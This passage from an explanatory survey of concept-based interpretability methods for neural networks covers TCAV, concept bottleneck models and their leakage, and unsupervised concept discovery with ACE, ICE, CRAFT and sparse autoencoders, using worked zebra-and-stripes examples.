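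A's sensitivity is eleven times B's, but each adds one to the count. If A's sensitivity fell from 2.2 to 0.001, the TCAV score would still be 0.75. Li points out that the sign depends only on the angle between the gradient and the CAV, and is positive below 90 degrees and negative above. The angle is about 82 degrees for B and about 98 for C, so B is counted and C is not, even though the two photographs have nearly the same weak relation to stripes. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that keeps the magnitude, but they chose the count because a single number for a whole class is easy to read.

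### How a direction can work when pixels don't

In the four-pixel example, no weighted sum of the pixels could accept both (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1) and reject their gray average. A CAV is also a weighted sum, but it could do better because it is a weighted sum of activations, which are non-linear functions of the pixels.

We add one layer of two neurons. Neuron A computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ and turns negative results into zero. Neuron B does the same with the signs of all four weights reversed.

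| Row of pixels | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rule "A + B is more than 1.5" accepts both striped rows and rejects the gray row and the other fourteen rows of black and white pixels. In this layer, "striped" is the direction (1, 1), or about (0.71, 0.71) after scaling to length 1. The earlier proof no longer applies because the two striped rows' activations average (1, 1), while the gray row's activations are (0, 0).

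A direction in activations can also describe a whole class at once. If the "zebra" score were A + B, its gradient with respect to the activations would be (1, 1) for both striped rows, and both would have a sensitivity of about 1.41. Its gradient with respect to the pixels would be (1, −1, 1, −1) for one row and (−1, 1, −1, 1) for the other, so any small pixel change that raises one row's score would lower the other's.

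I chose these two neurons by hand, so to speak, but there is a reason to expect something similar in trained networks.

A network computes its class scores as weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, so training favors activations that let a weighted sum distinguish the classes. "Striped" is not usually a class, but if a network uses stripes to recognize zebras, a weighted sum of its activations may well distinguish striped images from others too. This isn't guaranteed, and some concepts aren't linearly separable in any layer.

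### Testing against random images

Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even if the images within each set have nothing in common. In the two-unit layer, the direction (0.6, −0.8) is perpendicular to the CAV for "striped" and so is unrelated to stripes. The sensitivities of the four zebras along this direction are 0.4, 1.4, −1.4 and 0.3, and the score is again 0.75.

The opposite direction, (−0.6, 0.8), reverses the sign of every sensitivity and scores 0.25. Every direction has such an opposite, so directions chosen at random score 0.5 on average as long as no sensitivity is exactly zero, though a single direction can score far from 0.5.

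Kim and colleagues therefore fit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They keep the concept only if a two-sided t-test rejects the hypothesis that its scores average 0.5. Because the test is two-sided, a concept that consistently lowers the class score, with scores near 0.1, can also pass. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when they test several hypotheses.

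Later descriptions of the test differ a little. Li recommends at least ten random sets and compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained to separate one set of random images from another. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) also describes a comparison with random vectors. This seems safer than comparing with 0.5, because it measures how random directions score in the network being tested.

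An effect can pass the test and still be small. If 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the t-statistic of about 4.5 is highly significant, but a score of 0.52 is hardly worth reporting. All the runs also use the same striped images, so the test can't detect a badly chosen set of examples.

### Striped compared with dotted and meshed

A CAV for stripes made by comparing striped fabrics with random photographs may also pick up repeated patterns in general, which dotted fabrics have too. Kim and colleagues address this with *relative CAVs*, which replace the random photographs with examples of related concepts. For stripes, these are dotted and meshed textures.

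Suppose dotted images produce average activations of (5, 1) in the two-unit layer. Subtracting this from the striped average of (5, 4) leaves (0, 3), so the relative CAV is (0, 1). The first unit doesn't contribute because it responds equally to both patterns. The four zebras now have sensitivities of 1, −1, 1 and 0, and since zero doesn't count as positive, the score is 0.5. In this made-up example, much of the apparent effect of stripes came from having any pattern at all.

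In an example Li describes, both "striped" and "zigzagged" passed the significance test for "zebra", while "dotted" failed. "Zigzagged" could describe parts of a zebra, but the striped and zigzagged images probably also activate some of the same parts of the network. A relative CAV can show which of the two concepts matters more, but it is less suited to showing whether either matters, because one of two irrelevant concepts can still score higher than the other.

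### Zebras, fire engines and retinas

Kim and colleagues applied the method to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Stripes were important for "zebra", red for "fire engine", and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". Nearly everyone would have predicted these results, so they are more reassuring than informative. A less welcome result was that the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognize gender. For "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested.

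In one GoogLeNet layer, mixed4a, "dotted" also had a high score for "zebra". The significance test removed the CAVs in that layer, and among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

Stripes influenced the "zebra" score in earlier layers, while a concept of race had a stronger effect on the "ping-pong ball" score closer to the output. One plausible reason is that the network has combined texture with shape by the later layers.

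The accuracy of the linear classifiers is related evidence. On images held out from training, classifiers for colors did well in every layer, and those for objects and people improved in higher layers. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from a layer, but not that the rest of the network uses it, so Kim and colleagues also compute sensitivities.

Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for a software library, repeats the zebra test with 120 striped images and 50 zebras, using integrated gradients instead of plain gradients. Across three layers and two sets of random images, the TCAV score for stripes was always 0.98 or 1, meaning that stripes raised the "zebra" score for at least 49 of the 50 zebras. The tutorial also prints a measure that takes the size of each effect into account. In one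 layer, this measure was 2.20 with one random set and 1.08 with the other, while the TCAV score was 1 both times. The finding that stripes raise the "zebra" score therefore holds up well here, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

Researchers can also check whether a CAV matches the intended concept by using it to sort pictures. Kim and colleagues made a CAV for the concept "CEO" from photographs, then ranked pictures of stripes by how closely their activations lined up with it. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the photographs. A CAV can therefore reflect other things the examples share, including things that the person collecting them never thought about.

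The medical test involved diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The network graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). Doctors base the same grades on visible signs such as microaneurysms and laser treatment scars. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for an irrelevant one.

For level 1, microaneurysms had a high score, as they should, but so did a sign labeled HMA, which is more typical of level 2. This is consistent with the network's errors, since it often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1. This is a good example of what the method is for, but it rests on one expert's reading, and nobody changed the network's response to HMA to see whether the errors went away.

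### Zebras near the boundary

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much the results depend on the choice of random images. They proved that with ten times as many random images, the variance of the CAV itself falls to about a tenth. The proof covers several ways of fitting the CAV, and they confirmed the result on images, tables and text.

The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, often fell at first and then stopped falling, however many random images they added. They attribute this to inputs with a sensitivity at or near zero, whose sign can flip with a slight change in the CAV. In the two-unit example, an error that moved photograph B from 0.2 to −0.1 would lower the score from 0.75 to 0.5. More images would eventually settle the sign for B, but a photograph whose true sensitivity is zero would remain equally likely to come out positive or negative.

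They recommend splitting the random images into several modest batches, computing a score for each and averaging the scores. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) argue instead for using all the images to fit one CAV and replacing the count with a smooth version. Each input contributes Φ(αS(x)) instead of 0 or 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero. A larger α makes the curve steeper, and a very large α brings back the original count.

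With α = 1, the four zebras contribute 0.99, 0.58, 0.42 and 0.66, which average to a score of 0.66. The same error in B now lowers the score only to 0.63. Under the statistical model that Schnoor and colleagues use, a suitable α gives the same average score as the batches, with roughly a third less variance.

They also propose a setting that makes each contribution the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive. This is easy to interpret, but it still concerns only the sign, so a tiny positive sensitivity measured very precisely would contribute almost 1.

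### Concepts that come in degrees

A doctor examining a tumor sample may care about how large the cell nuclei are, and sorting images into "large nuclei" and "not large nuclei" would discard most of that information. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) replace the classifier with a linear regression. They measure the concept c in each image and find the vector v that minimizes the total squared error between v · h(x) and c(x). This *regression concept vector* points toward larger values of the measurement. The sensitivity is again the directional derivative of the network's output along the vector.

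To summarize the sensitivities, they use a score called Br:

Br = R² × (μ / σ).

R² measures how well the regression fits, with 1 for a perfect fit, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities. Graziani and colleagues then divide each score by the largest absolute value among the concepts, so that every score falls between −1 and 1. They introduce Br to account for magnitude, but it does so only partly, because doubling every sensitivity doubles both μ and σ and leaves their ratio unchanged. Br mainly reflects how consistent the effects are across images.

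The network in this test classified patches of breast tissue as tumor or non-tumor with about 92% accuracy. The concepts were measurements of the nuclei in 300 patches. Contrast, which measures how much the texture varies, had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. Correlation, which measures how closely neighboring pixels resemble each other, had scores of 0.1 and −1, so higher correlation pushed the network toward "non-tumor". These results agree with pathologists' grading system, in which unusually dark nuclei are a warning sign.

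The Euler number, a shape measurement, had a poor and unstable fit, so its vector may have been little more than a random direction. Its TCAV scores were still statistically significant in a t-test, with a p-value of 0.01. With Br, the p-value was 1.0, because a low R² pulls the Br score toward zero.

Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, extended the method to more than two classes and checked it on handwritten digits. The numbers of black and white pixels in an image add up to the same total, so their vectors should point in opposite directions, and the angle between them was 180 degrees. When they gave the images random numbers as a "concept", R² was zero or negative.

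They also found that discarding positions helps. Keeping only each channel's largest activation, wherever it occurred, raised R² for nuclei area from 0.46 to 0.60 in the deepest layer they tested, with similar gains for the three texture measurements. This would probably also help with stripes, which can appear anywhere in a photograph.

In the 2020 results for breast tissue, nuclei area had a TCAV score of 0.34 but a Br of 0.10. The sensitivity was therefore zero or negative for most patches, but the average was above zero, most likely because a minority of patches had large positive sensitivities. A reader who saw only the TCAV score would conclude that larger nuclei tend to count against "tumor", the opposite of what they would conclude from Br alone.

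### Why use examples

Defining a concept by examples lets the user decide what to test. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, considers this the chief advantage of TCAV, though he notes that examples give limited control over a concept's meaning. An earlier method could detect only concepts from a fixed list. With TCAV, a meteorologist can test the concept of a cyclone's eye by collecting satellite pictures of it. Yeh and colleagues cite a study that found this concept important for a network's prediction of Category 4 storms.

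Kim and colleagues also stress that users don't need to know much about machine learning and don't have to change or retrain the network. This matters because a hospital that already has an accurate model may be unwilling to replace it with a more understandable one. Users can also come up with a new concept years after the model was trained and test it quickly.

The examples that define a concept can also come from a table. Wenkmann and Garreau took "male" and "female" from a column of census data and used them to test a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They didn't have to collect examples because the column already sorted people into groups.

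Elsewhere, the examples do take work to prepare. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes trading annotation effort for explanations that clinicians can check directly. Li adds that abstract concepts need more examples, and mentions "happiness" as a hard case. Still, collecting a few dozen striped pictures takes far less work than labeling every image in a training set for stripes.

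The test doesn't change the network, so it also can't improve it. The doctor in the retinopathy study wanted the model to give HMA less weight, but a TCAV score doesn't provide a way to do that.

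## The view that a concept is a named variable the model must predict first

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from that list alone. Each concept has its own number, which a person can adjust. The argument for this design is that if people want explanations in terms of stripes, the model should compute "striped" and use it to predict the class, so that nobody has to search the model for stripes afterward.

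The idea goes back to early attribute models such as Lampert and colleagues' animal recognizer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived it for modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), partly because they saw problems with looking for concepts in a network that has already been trained. The network may never have learned the concept. Even if some direction in its activations predicts the concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only that concept changes. They also found that linear classifiers trained on an ordinary bird network's activations got about 9% of the concept labels wrong, compared with about 3% for bottleneck models.

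### From pixels to concepts to a class

A concept bottleneck model has the form

x → (c₁, …, cₖ) → y,

where x is the photograph, c₁ to cₖ are the predicted concept values and y is the class. In the notation f = g ∘ h of Kůr and colleagues, h now turns the photograph into k values between 0 and 1, and g turns those values into class scores. Koh and colleagues build h from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. During training, a penalty pushes each unit toward the label that people gave the photograph for that concept.

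Suppose a model has three concepts, "striped", "hoofed" and "horse-shaped", and computes its class scores like this:

- zebra = 5 × striped + hoofed + 2 × horse-shaped
- horse = 3 + hoofed + 2 × horse-shaped
- tiger = 3 + 5 × striped − 3 × hoofed

For a photograph of a muddy zebra, the model predicts only 0.2 for "striped" and so outputs "horse". A person who can see the stripes under the mud changes that value to 1.

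| | Striped | Hoofed | Horse-shaped | Zebra | Horse | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own values | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

The model now chooses "zebra". The formulas also show what went wrong, since "striped" had to be above 0.6 for "zebra" to beat "horse". No TCAV score is this precise, but the formulas start from the concept values, so they don't explain why the model gave "striped" a 0.2.

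That value still depends on many pixels. The bottleneck gives "striped" its own coordinate, so a person can change it and leave "hoofed" alone, but the photograph has no such coordinate. In the four-pixel example, (A + B)/2 could serve as the "striped" value. It is 1 for both striped rows and 0 for the gray one, and it is computed from all four pixels. The labels also don't specify which pixels the network should use. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) cites work in which concept predictors responded partly to the background.

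A correction changes only a number in the model. Koh and colleagues use the example of swelling, which might predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong value for swelling could still improve the diagnosis, even if treating the swelling would do nothing for the arthritis.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

In *independent* training, g learns from the true concept labels, so it only receives 0s and 1s until someone uses the finished model. In *sequential* training, h learns first, and g then learns from h's predictions, such as 0.2 and 0.9. This lets g adapt to h's mistakes. In *joint* training, g and h learn together by minimizing

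class error + λ × (sum of the concept errors).

A larger λ gives the concept labels more weight in training. When λ is close to 0, the labels have little effect, and the model is an ordinary classifier with concept names attached to some of its units.

Koh and colleagues compared these schemes on two tasks. One was to identify which of 200 bird species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing color. The other was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using 10 concepts such as bone spurs.

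| Training | Bird species wrong | Typical error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions of the knee grade, but it lowered accuracy on birds by a few percentage points. This makes sense because radiologists define the knee grade partly by those ten signs, while nobody defines a bird species by 112 yes-or-no attributes. On knees, the sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

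Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, but a large improvement required correcting several groups of related concepts. With all ten knee concepts corrected, independent training gave the best results, probably because g had been trained on true concept labels, which the corrections supplied. In a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, correcting the concepts made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

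The bird results are probably too optimistic. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. Each species then has a single fixed list of concept values, and someone who corrects the whole list comes close to telling the model the species. The simulated person who made these corrections also never made a mistake.

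They also pasted each species onto its own kind of background and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears against many backgrounds, and the background is a less useful clue to the concept than to the species.

### How extra information gets through

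A bottleneck should pass on only the concepts, but a value between 0 and 1 can also carry other information. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate this *leakage* with cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. A model can give cats a slightly higher value for "fur" and dogs a slightly higher value for "tail", and then tell them apart by comparing the two values.

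The same can happen with horses and donkeys, which are both hoofed and, let's say, both horse-shaped. Suppose the model predicts 0.98 for "hoofed" and 0.92 for "horse-shaped" when the animal is a horse, and the reverse when it is a donkey. It then computes

horse score − donkey score = 100 × (hoofed − horse-shaped),

which is 6 for horses and −6 for donkeys. The model gets both animals right, and all four concept values round to the correct answer, 1. Now someone looking at a horse confirms that it is horse-shaped and changes 0.92 to 1. The difference becomes −2, so a true correction has turned a right answer into a wrong one.

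Training rewards a model for encoding the class in small changes to a concept's predicted probability. With the usual logarithmic penalty, predicting 0.92 instead of 0.98 for a concept that is present adds about 0.06 to the concept error. If that difference lets the model separate two equally common classes instead of guessing, the class error falls by about 0.69. Joint training therefore favors this change unless λ, the weight on the concept error, is above about 10.

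Havasi and colleagues found that a joint bird model with λ = 0.01 named 82.1% of the birds correctly but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of them. This is a harsh test, but a model that passed only 0 and 1 to its final part got them all right for 68% of the birds. Corrections also quickly made the joint models worse.

### Hard values

The most direct remedy is to pass on only 0 or 1 for each concept. Both concepts are then 1 for the horse and the donkey alike, so the model cannot distinguish the two animals. This is correct for a model that predicts from those two concepts alone.

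Hard values also discard uncertainty if the model rounds, since 0.55 and 0.99 both become 1. Havasi and colleagues instead draw many random lists of 0s and 1s according to the predicted probabilities and average the resulting class predictions. They also predict the concepts one after another, each taking the earlier ones into account, so the model can learn that an animal with fur won't have scales. This increased the share of birds with every concept predicted correctly from 68.0% to 81.4%, and the share with the correct species from 79.5% to 81.7%, which nearly matches the leaky model.

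*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results. In its experiments, models with hard values started well behind and improved slowly when a person corrected only a few concepts. The problem was worst on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs whose 85 concepts include stripes. The paper's own models, which keep graded values but penalize excess information, gained accuracy steadily with each group of corrections.

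### Concept embeddings

A *concept embedding model* goes the other way and gives each concept more room. For each photograph, the network computes two vectors for "striped", one to use if stripes are present and one to use if they are absent. It also computes a probability p that they are present, and passes on the mixture

p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector).

If the vectors are (3, 1) and (0, 2) and p is 0.2, the mixture is (0.6, 1.8). If a person sees the stripes and sets p to 1, the final part of the model receives (3, 1). In the framework of Kůr and colleagues, an ordinary bottleneck is the special case where each vector is a single number between 0 and 1.

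The network computes both vectors from the photograph, so they can contain information unrelated to stripes, such as the length of the ears. A correction leaves that information in place, which is why these models can leak and still respond well to corrections. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, conclude that this extra information is the main source of the models' accuracy, and that the models favor accuracy over interpretability. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also argues that embeddings tend to make leakage worse.

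### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than the true concept does. For concept i, the score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted value of the concept, cᵢ is the true value and y is the class. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity gives about another, and H(y) is the number of bits needed to specify the class. In a collection that is half horses and half donkeys, H(y) is 1 bit. The true value of "horse-shaped" is 1 for every animal, so it gives no information about the class. The predicted value is 0.92 for every horse and 0.98 for every donkey, so it gives the whole bit, and the score is 1, the maximum. A companion score measures how much information the predicted concepts give about each other beyond what the true ones do.

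Accuracy figures can fail to reveal this. In one test on artificial data, two models were each about 99% accurate on both the concepts and the class. When the researchers corrected every concept, one model did as well as the true concepts allowed, but the other fell 30 percentage points short. The CTL score distinguished the two models. Across many models, its correlation with this shortfall was 0.72 for birds and 0.49 for skin lesions, compared with 0.44 and −0.06 for an older leakage measure.

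These scores are estimates, because nobody can compute mutual information exactly from a limited set of photographs. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose a related measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* and find that its stability depends on the kind of classifier used to estimate it.

### Is leakage always bad?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defends leakage on the grounds that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate. In a bird classification task with only 22 of the concepts, a bottleneck model with little leakage identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3%.

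On this view, leakage is benign if it supplies what the listed concepts lack, and if the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction changes. Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this by penalizing class errors that remain after every concept has been set to its true value. The horse-and-donkey trick fails under this penalty because setting both concepts to 1 erases the difference. The network has to store it somewhere a correction won't change, such as an unnamed unit.

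With this penalty, the 73.3% model improved as people corrected its concepts. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the low-leakage model, compared with 2.0 without the penalty. Two low-leakage models from different training runs matched on about 4.5.

This is a good argument that leakage need not ruin corrections. It is a weaker defense of the explanations, because about 26 points of accuracy came from unnamed units, and a list of concepts can't fully explain those predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that the alternative is a much worse classifier. That seems right for someone who mainly wants to identify birds, but a doctor might reasonably prefer a model whose predictions depend only on the listed concepts.

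### Labels from people and from language models

A bottleneck model needs a label for every concept in every training picture. The full bird dataset has 312 attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, or nearly 3.7 million labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found that 72 of the 123 papers they reviewed on these models, all published since 2020, used this dataset.

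Many researchers now use other models to label images with concepts. A language model lists concepts that help identify each class, such as "black and white stripes" for a zebra. A vision-language model, trained on images and text together, then scores how well each concept fits each photograph or marks it as present or absent.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested the labeling step in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* by giving several such systems the same concept lists experts had used. Label quality varied widely. On birds, one labeler had 97% precision (the share of its positive labels that were right) and 90% recall (the share of true cases it found). On simple computer-generated shapes, the best precision was 32%.

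The finished models often predicted the class well anyway. When the task was to predict gender from photographs of celebrities, one of them scored 0.99 out of 1 on the class and only 0.41 on the concepts. A bottleneck trained on human labels scored 0.95 and 0.75. Someone who compared only the class predictions would therefore have chosen the model with the worse explanations. Debole and colleagues used fairly small labelers, and larger ones would probably do better now.

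### How well current models work

Skirzyński and colleagues built artificial tasks in which they knew the true concepts and rule. One task was to check pictures of completed Sudoku boards. There were 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. Each model could decline to answer when unsure, as long as it was right 99% of the time when it did answer. A standard bottleneck answered for 79.8% of the boards, and an ordinary network for 2.6%. This task is ideal for a bottleneck because the concepts define the class completely.

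The other task was to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. An ordinary network was right 88% of the time. A standard bottleneck trained on the true concepts was right 84.5% of the time, or 92.0% once a person had corrected every concept. When it was trained on labels from a vision-language model instead, its accuracy was 71.9%, and perfect corrections lowered it to 53.6%.

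To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's predicted concept values to 0 or 1. This changed none of its answers about the concepts, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model had been relying on the exact values. They saw the same drop after corrections on two real datasets. Concept embedding models lost almost no accuracy, partly because they needed few corrections.

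The gain from correcting concepts also depends on which ones the corrector gets right. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. The language model was guessing about whether the robots had knees, the concept that needed correcting most often.

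A bottleneck lets people reduce a concept's weight, as the retinopathy doctor asked, but doing so can make corrections less useful. When the researchers forced the weight for knees to zero, accuracy before corrections went up, because the model had been detecting knees no better than chance. But knees did matter to the robot's type, so correcting every concept now added only 1 or 2 points, compared with about 8 before.

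Corrections can't help with a concept missing from the list. In one version of the task, the list included only the six foot shapes that appeared in the training pictures, and 40% of the test robots had other shapes. Every foot concept was correctly 0 for those robots, so the model had no way to represent whether their feet were pointy or flat. With every listed concept corrected, the model classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

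## The view that concepts should be taken from the network

A list of concepts written by people can leave out one that matters, as happened with the robots' feet, and this can also happen when people test a finished network. Ghorbani and colleagues used an algorithm to find the concepts a classifier relied on to recognize basketball photographs, and the most important was the players' jerseys. They then checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. Someone choosing the concepts by hand would probably have tested "ball", "hoop" and "court" instead.

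People may miss concepts that the network uses, even when the ones they thought of score highly. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still be far from enough to explain the predictions. They add that people who choose the concepts may just confirm what they already believed. On this view, researchers should find out what the network represents before asking what people would call it.

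### Clustering pieces of photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues' method, Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE), starts with a trained classifier and about 50 photographs of one class, such as zebras. It cuts each photograph into superpixels three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that some pieces can hold a large part of the animal and others only a patch of hide. It stretches every piece to the classifier's input size and records the activations in a late layer. It then clusters pieces with similar activations and discards those that fit their cluster badly. Each remaining cluster is a concept and gets a TCAV score.

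A concept is still a set of examples here, but the network's activations determine which examples belong together. Many results were unsurprising. For example, the tires and the police logo were important for identifying police vans, and the asphalt was not. A less predictable result was that the lights mattered more than the seats for identifying carousels.

Each piece can belong to only one group, so a striped leg behind tall grass has to count as either stripes or grass. ACE also loses the information in the pieces it throws out, and nobody can work backward from the groups to the model's prediction to measure how much was lost.

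### Splitting activations into parts that add up

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replace group membership with amounts, so a position in a photograph can contain some stripes and some grass. Their method is known as ICE. In a convolutional layer, the list of channel activations at one position describes the part of the photograph around it. ICE stacks the lists from many photographs into a table V, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and looks for two smaller tables S and P such that

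V = SP + U.

Each row of P is a component, a direction in the layer's channels. S holds the amount of each component at each position, and U is the remainder. The user chooses the number of components, and an algorithm then makes the sum of the squared entries of U as small as it can without using negative numbers in S or P. This is called *non-negative matrix factorization*.

Suppose a layer has three channels, and ICE finds the components (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). Here are four positions in a zebra photograph:

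| Position | Activations | Amount of component 1 | Amount of component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Neck | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Legs in tall grass | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Grass | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |

The flank is twice component 1, and the legs are the sum of the two components. The components fit this example exactly, but in a real network they would always leave a remainder.

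ICE works best on the last convolutional layer, because many networks average that layer over all positions and then take a weighted sum for each class. If the weights for "zebra" are (1, 0, 0.5), component 1 has a weight of 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.5 = 2, and component 2 has a weight of 1. The average amounts of the components are 1 and 0.5, so they contribute 2 and 0.5 to the "zebra" score, which is 2.5 plus a constant. A fifth of that 2.5 comes from component 2, which looks like grass, and testing only "stripes" and "mane" would have missed it.

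Because the method doesn't allow negative numbers, it can only add components together. Principal component analysis (PCA), a more common way to factor a table, allows negative amounts and can produce something like "stripes minus grass", which is hard to picture. Zhang and colleagues found that PCA reproduced the network's predictions slightly better than their method did, and that clustering did worst.

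People found PCA's components much harder to use. In a study with 157 participants, each person saw a highlighted part of a photograph and chose which of five components it belonged to, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, participants chose correctly 74.4% of the time with non-negative factorization, 66.3% with clustering and 37.8% with PCA. The order was the same in two further tests, but non-negative factorization's lead over clustering was statistically significant in only one of the three tests.

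*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) factors the activations of rectangular crops, so it doesn't have to fill in the area around an oddly shaped piece. It uses the photographs that the model assigns to a class, including its mistakes, because the aim is to explain the model rather than the labels. If a component seems to mix several things, *CRAFT* takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factors them again in an earlier layer. People who were shown a crop and asked to choose between the original component and a finer one chose the finer one about three quarters of the time.

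### Sparse autoencoders

ICE and CRAFT describe a class with at most a few dozen components. A *sparse autoencoder* can have more components than the layer has units, but it uses only a few for any one input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that the reasoning is that a collection of images may involve a huge number of concepts, while a single image contains very few.

The autoencoder is a small extra network. Its encoder turns a layer's activations x into a list of amounts z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂. In one common version, training minimizes

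‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the amounts, multiplied by a number λ that the user picks, and it pushes most of the amounts to zero. Another version keeps only the K largest amounts and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the autoencoder has three components: "stripes" at (1, 0), "grass" at (0, 1) and "water" at (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with activations (3, 4) could be 3 of stripes plus 4 of grass, or 5 of water. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favors water. This is how two units can represent three concepts. That choice can be wrong, though, because the photograph might show stripes and grass.

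The idea is older than its use on networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces it to neuroscientists who split natural images into sparse parts and found that the parts matched the activity of cells in the visual cortex surprisingly well. Most recent work is on language models, but *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes vision studies that recovered object parts, textures and attributes, so one could expect to find a concept like "stripes".

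*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. If every striped thing in the data also has hooves, a single component may cover both stripes and hooves. Sometimes one concept is instead split across several components.

Sparse autoencoders have also done badly in tests on known concepts. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier that used the autoencoder's feature values did no better than one that used the language model's activations directly. This makes sense, because an imperfect reconstruction of the activations can't add information they lack.

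Peng and colleagues reply that the autoencoder is for cases where nobody knows what to look for. In speeches from the US Congress, for example, one component responded to people named Katie or Kathryn, a concept that anyone would be unlikely to test for. It seems reasonable to use a CAV to test for a concept someone already has in mind, such as stripes, and an autoencoder to look for concepts they might have missed, such as grass.

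### How a component gets its name

All of these methods produce numbered components. People name each component by looking at the images or pieces of images that contain the most of it, much as Achtibat and colleagues named channels.

Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe groups found by ACE in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most frequent word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". That's decent agreement, but these are different concepts, since a photograph of someone from behind would be labeled 1 for "person" and 0 for "face".

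Zhang and colleagues also let people write their own descriptions, because picking from a fixed list could make a component look clearer than it is. In two of the three tests, people had much more trouble recognizing PCA's components than those of the other methods, but their descriptions of PCA's components were not significantly less alike. So people can agree fairly well on a word without knowing well what it applies to.

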